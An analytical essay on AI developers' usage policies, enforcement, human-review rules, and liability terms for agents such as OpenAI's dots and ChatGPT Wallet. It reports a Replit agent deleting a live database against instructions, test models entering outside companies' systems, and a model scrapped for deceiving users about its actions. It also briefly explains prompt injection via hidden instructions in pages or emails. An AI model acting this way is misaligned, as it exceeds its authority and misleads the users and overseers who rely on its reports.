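The policies still differ widely. The table uses the current versions from OpenAI and Anthropic, the November 2025 terms that Davidson and colleagues studied, and the 2024 versions in Klyman's survey for Meta and Mistral.

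| Developer | Date | Sexual content involving adults | Political persuasion | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans breaching other people's systems |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans deception and voter suppression | Bans attacks without the owner's authorisation |
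| Google | November 2025 | Bans explicit content | Bans undermining democratic processes | General ban on illegal activity |
| xAI | November 2025 | No specific ban | No specific ban | General ban on illegal activity |
| DeepSeek | November 2025 | Bans explicit content | No specific ban | Bans compromising computer systems |
| Meta | April 2024 | Bans content related to prostitution or sexual violence | No ban on campaigning | General ban on illegal content |
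| Mistral | April 2024 | Bans content related to prostitution or sexual violence | No ban on campaigning | General ban on illegal content |

The lack of a specific ban doesn't mean a use is allowed. Davidson and colleagues' table has no entry for Google or xAI under attacks on computer systems, but they note in the text that all five companies had some language about disrupting services.

OpenAI has done roughly what it said in 2021 that it would do about sexual content. Its policy no longer has a general ban on adult material, although its models may still refuse to produce it. Anthropic bans even erotic chat between a consenting adult and Claude. Fear of serious harm seems an unlikely reason for this ban, and no general law requires it, so concern for reputation is the likelier explanation. Anthropic may also think, as OpenAI once did, that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a partial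 one.

A candidate's staff can use Claude to draft an honest leaflet under the candidate's own name, but they cannot use ChatGPT because OpenAI bans political campaigning. OpenAI only has to recognise campaign material to enforce its rule, while Anthropic also has to judge whether the material is deceptive. Anthropic was one of the nine startups that banned political content in 2024, so it has since moved to a narrower rule that is harder to enforce. The two companies could be equally worried about election interference and still disagree about how much honest campaigning to restrict to prevent it.

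OpenAI and Anthropic agree most closely on hacking, probably because hacking is already illegal without the system owner's permission. A security firm can use Claude to attack a client's network if the client has agreed, but Anthropic's automatic safeguards may block the work unless the firm has joined its verification programme.

Since November 2026, Anthropic has also banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models.

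A scandal over Grok showed that a ban does little if the developer doesn't enforce it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok to make at least 20,000 sexualised images, including images of women and children undressed without consent, according to Davidson and colleagues. The images of children broke xAI's terms. xAI had no term that specifically covered non-consensual intimate content of adults, and Davidson and colleagues found none in Anthropic's or DeepSeek's terms either. Anthropic's current policy explicitly bans such images. Anthropic may have added the ban more because of the scandal than because of any change in what Claude can do.

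### How often developers enforce the rules

In 2023, only 3 of 10 leading developers explained how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification for enforcement actions, according to Klyman. By May 2024, 10 of 14 had disclosed at least some details about enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Anthropic now publishes how many accounts it bans. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or roughly one for every 30 appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, almost eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026).

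These numbers are weaker evidence about dangerous uses than they seem. Anthropic counts bans for any breach of its terms, including use from a country it doesn't serve, and one spammer can open thousands of accounts. The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection or simply more users. The low rate of successful appeals could mean that the bans were mostly right or that Anthropic is reluctant to reverse them.

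OpenAI's figures cover a narrower set of harms. In *Trust & transparency*, the company says that in the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation cases. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, so legal duty explains at least part of this reporting.

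OpenAI also voluntarily publishes case studies of scams and propaganda. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since it began publishing these reports in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI described banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and to romance scammers, some of whom posed as a dating agency, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). The cases show that OpenAI enforces some of its prohibitions, but they include only violations it caught and chose to publish.

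## Rules for medical, legal, financial and other high-stakes uses

OpenAI and Anthropic ban some uses and allow others only if a person checks the model's work. These review rules cover uses where a mistake can harm someone's health or make them lose money, their home or their job. Anthropic's version, in force since November 12, 2026, is more detailed.

### What Anthropic requires

Anthropic sets conditions for recommendations in 11 areas: law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. It defines each area by listing activities.

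The medical area extends to mental health and includes diagnosing a condition, recommending or changing a treatment or dose, and interpreting someone's symptoms or test results to decide how urgently they need care. Finance covers personalised recommendations to buy, sell, hold or allocate money among specific investment products, as well as advice on a person's own taxes and preparation of their tax return. Anthropic exempts general information, such as explaining to a customer how index funds work, but telling her to move $20,000 of savings into a particular fund is a high-risk recommendation.

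A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone receives it as advice or carries it out. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The business must also tell the person affected that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but it needn't name Claude.

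Anthropic waives human review for some decisions that are wholly in the person's favour. An insurer can let Claude approve a knee operation that a surgeon has ordered, but someone has to review a refusal or a partial approval. Loans aren't on the list of exceptions, so a bank needs a reviewer even to approve a mortgage. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the reason may be that a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it.

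Separate rules apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone. They cover vehicles and robots in shared spaces, machinery that can crush people, hazardous energy or materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems and industrial processes. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic.

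Limits on things like speed, force or dose must work independently of the model. If a factory sets its robot arm's controller to a maximum of half a metre per second, the arm won't exceed that speed even if Claude commands two metres per second and the supervisor isn't watching. An infusion pump can cap a dose in the same way, but no simple device can block a wrong diagnosis, so for advice Anthropic relies on the reviewer.

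### Changes since 2023

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from automating decisions about credit, jobs and housing. It also required businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a professional review all the content they provided.

In June 2024 Anthropic replaced its ban on automated decisions with conditions. A landlord could now use Claude to assess tenants if a qualified professional reviewed each decision. Anthropic allowed riskier uses and relied on its customers to make them safe. It extended the review requirement to seven categories, including insurance and journalism, but limited it to advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals.

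Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the requirements to consumer-facing output from September 2025. A company selling Claude-based research software to law firms no longer had to arrange for a lawyer to review the results. In effect, this left the checking to the firms, whose lawyers have their own professional duties.

The November 2026 version returns some responsibility to businesses that don't deal with consumers. Anthropic's test is now whether a recommendation concerns an individual. An employer that uses Claude to set warehouse workers' shifts or evaluate their performance clearly has to follow the rules, although the workers aren't its consumers. Publishers have fewer duties because automatically generated media content is no longer on the list (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

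Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. According to Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), the company holds that the duties are the same and only their scope is clearer. That claim is debatable for the employer in the example. Cornelißen also warns product teams that a customer or their own legal department can now cite the explicit wording against them.

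Two smaller edits may matter in a dispute. In 2024 Anthropic made the customer's business responsible for the accuracy of what it delivered, but now the "qualified person" remains responsible. A hospital's contract can't by itself make its doctors liable to Anthropic, since they didn't sign it, but the wording could help Anthropic argue that a professional had taken charge of the decision. Rijo notes that Anthropic also used to act when it learned of a violation and now acts when it suspects one. A clinic could therefore lose access before anyone establishes whether its reviews were adequate.

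### OpenAI's two rules

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT continued to answer medical and legal questions, although some people thought the ban would stop it. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour was unchanged (Kanchwala, 2025, *'No Change In Our Terms', ChatGPT Exec Denies Reports Of Restrictions*).

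The October wording left it unclear whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT about her own eviction was breaking the rules. In November 2026 OpenAI reworded the ban to cover "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. The tenant's question is now clearly allowed, but a company that offers tenants an eviction chatbot has to involve a lawyer and can't imply that the chatbot holds professional credentials.

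OpenAI's other rule requires human review of high-stakes automation. In 2025 the rule covered "decisions", but the current version covers "actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. An AI agent that files a benefits claim therefore needs a reviewer even if it makes no decisions. The rule's 12 areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's but also include critical infrastructure and migration.

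OpenAI is much less specific than Anthropic about the review. It doesn't require reviewers to have training or the power to change the result, and it doesn't define "appropriate involvement". It also makes no exception for favourable decisions. The rules for individuals are stricter on paper, because OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using output about a person to make medical decisions about them. A nurse who uses her personal ChatGPT account to sort patients by urgency breaks those terms even if a doctor checks every case.

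### Products sold for medicine and finance

OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Financial Services, but according to its service terms, none of its services is meant for diagnosing or treating illness. Users of the healthcare product must verify its information. They must not rely "primarily or solely" on it for decisions about a patient, or use it to analyse medical images, heart traces or genomic sequences.

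OpenAI sells its healthcare product to hospitals but disclaims the main things hospitals do. The product has other uses, such as writing letters and summarising records, but American law probably explains the wording better. Software can count as a medical device, regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A 2016 statute exempts some software that supports clinicians, provided that it doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals and isn't meant to be what the clinician primarily relies on. OpenAI's restrictions on the healthcare product follow these conditions almost phrase by phrase. The restrictions are therefore better evidence of how OpenAI wants regulators to classify the product than of how often it expects the product to be wrong.

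OpenAI describes its financial products and their output as "for informational purposes only" and says it gives no investment advice through them. Customers remain responsible for their decisions. The disclaimer is probably meant to keep OpenAI from having to register as an investment adviser, as American firms that give investment advice for pay generally must.

Healthcare customers that send patient data to OpenAI also sign an addendum. In the November 2024 version, which may since have changed, OpenAI caps its liability under the addendum at $1 million or three times the customer's annual fees, whichever is greater. For a clinic paying $60,000 a year, the cap would be $1 million, nearly 17 times the usual one. But OpenAI also disclaims responsibility in the addendum for any diagnosis or course of treatment, so the higher cap mostly helps a clinic whose patient records leak.

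### Whether the rules are a liability shield

Several lawyers think the licensed-advice rule exists mainly to protect OpenAI. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, described it as an attempt to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, thought the wording would make malpractice claims harder, because a client normally has to show that someone agreed to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another AI lawyer, suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking the terms, but doubted that anyone knew whether the defence would work.

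The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI changed the rule without changing ChatGPT. FindLaw, a legal information website, compared the arrangement to "a figurative nudge and a wink". The rule also binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI. A startup may break the policy if its chatbot gives patients tailored answers with no doctor involved, even though OpenAI offers patients the same answers through ChatGPT.

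Karan Singhal, the head of OpenAI's health AI team, said ChatGPT was never a substitute for professional advice but helps people understand legal and health information. Leong herself thought people bear some responsibility for understanding that a machine isn't their doctor or lawyer. A startup that advertises a "virtual doctor" invites more trust than a general chatbot does, which is a reason to impose stricter rules on the startup.

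*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the American law firm Baker Donelson, interprets the October change as an attempt to limit liability but also lists state laws with similar aims. Illinois prohibits AI therapy unless a licensed professional delivers the service. California prohibits AI products from suggesting that they hold a medical licence, much as OpenAI now does. Since January 2025, California has also required a disclaimer on AI-generated clinical messages to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and approved them. Anthropic is stricter and requires both disclosure and professional review.

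The November rewording is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't only want to protect itself. The old wording would have let OpenAI argue that the tenant asking about her eviction had broken its rules. OpenAI lost little by giving up that argument, because its consumer terms still tell her not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. The rules are probably meant to protect both OpenAI and its users. Neither purpose is a very good answer to Roberts's objection that people who can't afford a lawyer will keep using ChatGPT for legal advice, since requiring a professional doesn't provide them with one.

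### A clinic's symptom checker

Suppose a clinic in Sacramento wants a chatbot to ask patients about their symptoms and tell them whether to rest, book an appointment or go to the hospital. The clinic's duties depend on whose model it uses. The OpenAI column assumes that the clinic has signed the 2024 healthcare addendum.

| Question | Built on Claude | Built on an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check the advice? | A qualified person, before the patient receives it | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement"; only trained and licensed staff may use the output for care |
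| Must the clinic test the model? | It must judge whether output is suitable, with no set test | It must test accuracy in its own use |
| What must the clinic tell patients? | That they are talking to AI, and that AI helped produce the advice | It must not present output as human work or imply that the AI has medical credentials |
| Whom does the developer hold responsible for the advice? | The qualified person who reviewed it | The clinic and its staff; OpenAI disclaims liability for diagnoses |

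The clinic can't offer instant personal advice under Anthropic's rules. If 200 patients use the chatbot each day and a nurse spends three minutes on each case, the clinic needs ten hours of nursing time a day. This removes much of the saving that made the chatbot attractive.

In an emergency, such as crushing chest pain, a patient shouldn't have to wait for a nurse to approve the words "call 911". Anthropic doesn't require this review for fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual. The clinic could therefore program the chatbot to show the emergency number whenever a patient ticks "chest pain", but that wouldn't help a patient with less typical symptoms.

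Suppose such a patient reports an aching jaw, nausea and tiredness. The model suggests indigestion, and the nurse approves the answer after 40 seconds, but the patient is having a heart attack. The patient will probably sue the clinic first. Under American malpractice law, a nurse is negligent for taking less care than a reasonable nurse would have taken, and employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The clinic is unlikely to recover its losses from either developer, since neither promises accurate output.

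The patient can sue the developer too, and the limits in the clinic's contract don't bind her. The developer would argue that the professional who reviewed the advice was the real cause of the harm. Courts accept a related argument for prescription drugs, whose makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. Courts haven't settled whether that argument extends to AI models, and it may not help a developer whose model was defective.

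If the clinic had skipped the review, it would have broken the usage policy and would owe Anthropic an uncapped indemnity if the patient sued Anthropic as a result. The patient's lawyer might also cite the policy as evidence of what a careful clinic would have done. So a rule that protects the developer can also help an injured patient, but only in a claim against the clinic.

### Whether reviewers catch the errors

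This division of responsibility makes sense only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

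Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2023 when they asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, about 76% with a standard AI model, and 62% with a deliberately biased one. Images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model didn't help significantly. Chatbots seem to cause similar problems. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI scored 85% with error-free advice from ChatGPT and 73% when the advice on half the cases contained planted errors.

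Nobody's health was at stake in these experiments, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients. But the researchers also planted far more errors than a good model would make, and clinicians might become less careful in practice because people who rarely see an error tend to stop looking for it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a search task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

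If the same pattern held for medical advice, improving a model would make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Patients would still be better off overall, because errors that slipped past the reviewer would fall from 3.5% of answers with a model that is wrong half the time to 0.3% with one that is wrong once in a hundred answers. But the nurse reviewing the answers would be responsible for errors she had become much less likely to notice. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

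Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, and those with access to GPT-4 did about as well as those without it (76% and 74%). GPT-4 alone scored roughly 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Models have improved a lot since then, so a reviewer who overrules one today may be wrong more often. This weakens the argument that review makes advice more accurate, at least on written cases. A nurse can still examine the patient or ask a question that the model's output left out, and the patient can hold responsible someone who has a licence and probably insurance.

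Review would probably work better if a nurse recorded her own opinion before seeing the model's, so that the suggestion couldn't influence her first impression. The clinic could also add known errors to her queue to check that she is paying attention, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Anthropic and OpenAI require neither practice and set no minimum time per case. A nurse who approves 200 answers a day at 40 seconds each arguably complies with OpenAI's rule, and with Anthropic's too unless Anthropic decides that 40 seconds isn't "meaningful".

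## OpenAI's terms for agents that act and spend money

An AI agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, so it may send an email or pay a bill before anyone checks its work, whereas a nurse can read a chatbot's advice before the patient does. OpenAI launched its agents for ChatGPT users, called dots, on September 29, 2026. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, explains that each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and to users in Europe, and turned them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

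### What the user takes on

ConductAtlas (2026) dates the clause on "Dots and Agentic Features" to September 30, a day after the launch. Under this clause, the user decides what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and is responsible for what it does and shares on her behalf. She must supervise it in a way "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing its actions and messages. She is also responsible for its purchases. OpenAI expects her to give it suitable guidance on what to buy, watch her accounts, and promptly report errors to her bank or payment provider.

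The sliding scale for oversight is sensible, since a $9 sandwich order needs less checking than a $9,000 transfer. But the user is responsible for the cost of the dot's mistakes even if she reviews everything carefully. Like the duty to check ChatGPT's answers, the oversight duty mostly gives OpenAI a second argument if a court refuses to enforce the term that makes her responsible.

OpenAI bases the clause on the idea that the user is in charge, but it advertises dots as assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In one of its examples, a dot notices that a user's internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal, though she never mentioned the bill. Likewise, a company on ChatGPT Enterprise gets dots without switching anything on, though under the clause the company decides how to use them.

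The clause changes less than it seems to, because OpenAI already made individuals responsible for all activity under their accounts. That rule dates from when the main worry was someone else using a user's password. However, ConductAtlas compared OpenAI, Visa, Stripe, PayPal, Coinbase and Robinhood in June 2026 and found no clear rule on whether the AI company, the payment network or the card issuer was liable for an agent's unwanted purchase. Three months later, OpenAI had a clear rule making the user responsible.

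### Connected apps

A separate clause covers apps, which let ChatGPT exchange information with other companies' services and act on them, for example by requesting a restaurant table. Users are "solely responsible" for the actions they take through apps. OpenAI also tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. At 20 minutes per document, reading both for 12 apps would take eight hours. OpenAI takes no responsibility for users' data once another company's app has received it.

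In its terms for app makers, OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for the content of the requests that ChatGPT sends to their systems. Suppose a dot uses a rental company's app and orders 40 chairs for a party instead of four. The customer is responsible for the order and the rental company can't hold OpenAI responsible for the number, so the two have to resolve a mistake that neither of them made.

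### A ticket to Lisbon

Dots can now pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 for Pro subscribers in the United States. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with her face, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real one.

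Suppose a subscriber asks her dot for a refundable flight from Chicago to Lisbon for under $900. The dot finds a travel agency's page with "free cancellation" across the top, but the agency limits this to hotels in the small print. The dot picks a $780 ticket and describes it as refundable, and she approves the purchase with her fingerprint. Two weeks later she has to cancel the trip and learns that the ticket is non-refundable.

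Under OpenAI's terms she bears the loss because, as with the subscriber whose espresso machine was ruined, OpenAI broke no promise. The agent clause also makes her responsible for the transaction and expects her to have reviewed it. The liability cap is high enough to cover the ticket this time. If she pays $200 a month for a year, it would be $2,400, about three times the ticket's price. ChatGPT Wallet's own terms also apply, so she should check whether they are more generous.

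She can next ask the travel agency for a refund. Users of the wallet buy directly from businesses, which control returns and refunds, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The agency will probably cite the fare rules. American rules have long required airlines to let passengers either cancel within 24 hours or hold a fare for that long, if they book at least a week before departure, but these rules don't apply to travel agencies. If the dot had bought from an airline that allows cancellations, and she had checked the booking that evening, she could have got her money back.

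She could also accuse the agency of deceptive advertising. The agency would reply that a person would have read the small print, and that its banner didn't deceive her because she never saw it. Consumer law developed around people reading advertisements, and courts have rarely had to decide what happens when only a customer's software reads them. If a travel blogger had published the misleading page instead, the agency would have done nothing wrong.

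Her remaining option is to dispute the charge with her card issuer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises that users keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", of which a defective item is the standard example. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50, but she authorized this one. Her best chance is to tell the issuer that the agency misdescribed the ticket and send a screenshot of the banner.

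She would probably do no better with Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, which also accepts purchases by agents. Link holds users responsible even when an agent picks a different product or merchant than they intended, and advises them to contact their "agent platform" about the error. If that platform is OpenAI, its terms refer the user back to the payment provider.

Link does consider refunds for some failures, such as a duplicate charge or a payment made without the user's biometric approval. It pays at most $500 per transaction, so even if her ticket qualified, she would lose $280.

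The fingerprint is important evidence in all these disputes because it records what the user authorized. It protects her from a dot that shops without asking and everyone else from her complaint. How much it proves depends on what the screen showed. OpenAI mentions the items, the total and the card, but the screen might not show a fare's refund conditions. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, makes a similar distinction in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), writing that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge."

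OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits the users set on spending, categories or time. The subscriber would then approve "travel, up to $900, this month" and might never see the ticket, so the record would be even weaker evidence of whether she wanted it.

A consumer in Munich might have a stronger case. She can't use the wallet yet, but the clause on purchases covers any payment method a user gives a dot. Because OpenAI promises European users reasonable skill and care, she could argue that a careful service would have read the whole page.

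### Who is bound by an agent's purchase

American law gives the subscriber little support for arguing that no contract exists because a program chose the ticket. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by 49 states, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were agreeing to. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

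The model statute sometimes lets a person undo a transaction if she made a mistake, such as typing 10 instead of 1, while dealing with a company's automated system that gave her no chance to correct it. She must act promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. But the rule covers a human's mistake in dealing with another party's program, so it doesn't obviously help someone whose own program made the mistake.

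Courts have also held people to trades they would never have made themselves. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a cryptocurrency exchange had completed sales at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. A contract can fail if one side knew the other was mistaken, so the judges asked whether the programmer of the winning side's software had known of any mistake, and found that he had not. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but when a dot chooses a ticket, no programmer has decided on that choice.

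The United Nations' trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracts in 2024 that addresses unexpected actions more directly. It generally attributes a system's action to the person using the system, even if the result was unexpected. An optional article would stop the other party from relying on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. For example, a shop that received an order for 4,000 toothbrushes from a private household might have to ask before shipping. The article wouldn't help the subscriber with the $780 ticket, because that purchase looks normal.

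The statutes determine whether she owes the travel agency, but not whether the company behind her agent owes her anything. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for such mistakes "murky". A human assistant or travel agent who ignored an instruction to buy a refundable ticket could owe the customer compensation, because agency law requires agents to follow instructions with reasonable care. That law applies to people and companies, not to programs. OpenAI's clause makes it harder to argue that OpenAI itself took on a travel agent's duties.

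### Other developers and coding tools

Programmers gave agents authority earlier than most people did, so the terms for coding tools are a good place to look for alternatives. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents covering nine tools, as they stood on February 12, 2026. Two researchers read each document separately and sorted the clauses into four groups: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and delegation. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

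All nine companies made users responsible for whether the code was correct and legal. They differed more in whether users also had to pay when a third party sued. The table adds OpenAI's newer clause to some of the terms in the study.

| Company | Date of terms | What the user answers for | Claims or losses the user must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | November 2026 | A dot's actions, messages and purchases | None for individuals; businesses cover claims related to their use |
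| Anthropic | October 2025 | Use of Claude's "Actions", at the user's own risk | Individuals cover claims too |
| Cursor | January 2026 | Unauthorized use, broken laws and submitted content | Claims arising from any of these |
| Replit | August 2025 | Errors in generated code | Any loss to Replit from the customer's use |
| JetBrains | May and September 2025 | Whatever the user submits | Claims related to inputs and outputs |

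Anthropic added agents to its consumer terms about a year before OpenAI did. Its terms define "Actions" to include manipulating software and interacting with other systems. Microsoft appears in the study only through its subsidiary GitHub, whose Copilot terms require users to ensure that "suggestions" break no law and infringe no rights, a term that fits tools that propose code better than tools that change it. The Google terms in the study have standard disclaimers that predate most agents, although Google has since extended its cloud customers' indemnity to breaches involving AI agents.

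Treude concludes that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a task counts as doing it oneself. OpenAI's later clause explicitly refers to delegation, as the "authority" a user gives a dot, but it also assigns the consequences to the user.

The sample is small and somewhat uneven. It mixes consumer terms with product licences, leaves out big companies' negotiated contracts, and covers Amazon's tool only through a 2023 service-level agreement. But the main finding doesn't depend on borderline readings, because all nine companies' documents support it.

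In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and had told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive apologized publicly and announced safeguards to separate test databases from live ones, but the terms that Treude studied, which took effect a few weeks later, still put such losses on the customer.

Vercel, which hosts websites, has also rewritten its terms to cover actions by AI on a customer's account. It calls this "shared responsibility" and distinguishes its own AI services from tools the customer has connected. This distinction is useful because Vercel can fix its own agent but not somebody else's. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction and makes users responsible for an agent that OpenAI built and runs.

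### When the developer runs the agent

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered outside companies' systems. In a September assessment of its own cases, Anthropic blamed both the set-up, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake, and the models, which had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

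The customer contracts didn't govern these tests, because a developer that tests its own model has no customer. Nobody had accepted responsibility for the agent's actions. The companies whose systems the models entered hadn't accepted any terms either, so they could still sue. If a developer hires another company to run a test, the two can divide responsibility however they like in their contract.

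Developers may have been consistent in taking the blame, because OpenAI's clause makes whoever decides an agent's access, instructs it and oversees it responsible, and in an internal test that is the developer. But Anthropic also blamed the models' own conduct, and the customer contracts make no exception for that. If a business's dot ignored signs that it should stop and entered a supplier's system, the business would be responsible for the model's recklessness as well as for its own poor instructions. The supplier could sue OpenAI, and OpenAI could ask the business to pay.

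These incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary dot would do something similar, because the developers were testing the models' ability to hack. They are better evidence that supervision can fail, since the people who ran the tests knew far more about the models than a ChatGPT subscriber does, and some still gave the models access they hadn't intended to give.

### Whether users can supervise an agent

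The case for making users responsible is strongest when a decision depends on what the user wants. OpenAI can't know whether a particular traveller would consider a $780 non-refundable ticket a mistake or a bargain. She can set a low spending limit, keep the dot out of her savings account, or book the flight herself. If OpenAI paid for every disappointing purchase, she would have less reason to give clear instructions, and some people would claim that a dot had misunderstood them when they had changed their minds.

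Checking every step an agent takes can be impractical. Suppose a dot takes 1,000 small steps overnight, such as opening pages, filling in forms and answering messages, and gets each one right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of making at least one. Spending 15 seconds checking each step would take more than four hours, which defeats the purpose of having a dot, and the messages would already have been sent. Treude notes that the contracts assume users can check the results, and that checking gets harder as tools do more on their own.

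A user could rely on a summary instead, but only if the agent reports honestly. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. OpenAI deserves credit for not releasing the newer model. But OpenAI had a way to discover this kind of problem in advance, and a user reviewing her dot's report did not.

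Users are also badly placed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an agent that reads it. Users may not be able to see these instructions, while OpenAI can train its models to resist them and can spot the same trick across many accounts. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, OpenAI lists safeguards such as confirmations before high-impact actions, monitoring for injections, and a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites. It adds that these don't eliminate all risks and users should keep monitoring the agent. The clause on dots makes no exception for purchases caused by hidden instructions.

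Treude suggests assigning responsibility by stage, so that different parties can be responsible for starting a task, approving a plan and carrying it out. In the Lisbon example, the subscriber started the task with a clear instruction and approved a total. The dot misread the page and misdescribed the ticket. If OpenAI kept a log of the instruction, the page and the description, an arbitrator could tell these failures apart.

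A developer could then promise to refund purchases that plainly contradict a written instruction. If a subscriber's dot made 50 purchases a year at an average of $80, and one in 1,000 contradicted her instructions, full refunds would cost $4 per subscriber per year. If one in 20 did, refunds would cost $200, and disputes over vague instructions would add to that. Link already makes a similar promise for charges that lack the user's biometric approval, which it can check in its own records.

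OpenAI has so far paid to build safeguards but has not agreed to cover losses when they fail. It first limited the wallet to American Pro subscribers, partly to learn from them, and it requires approval for every purchase. These precautions suggest that it expects some purchases to go wrong.

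## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses

Developers usually lose little by keeping a clause in a usage policy, because a customer who dislikes it can quietly buy another model. In February 2026, however, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of Claude, even though the Pentagon had threatened to cut it off from defence work. The lawsuits that followed made public some of Anthropic's private emails, parts of its military terms and its forecast of its own losses. Few other disputes show as clearly which uses a developer will refuse and how much money it will risk by refusing them.

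### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its public policy, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

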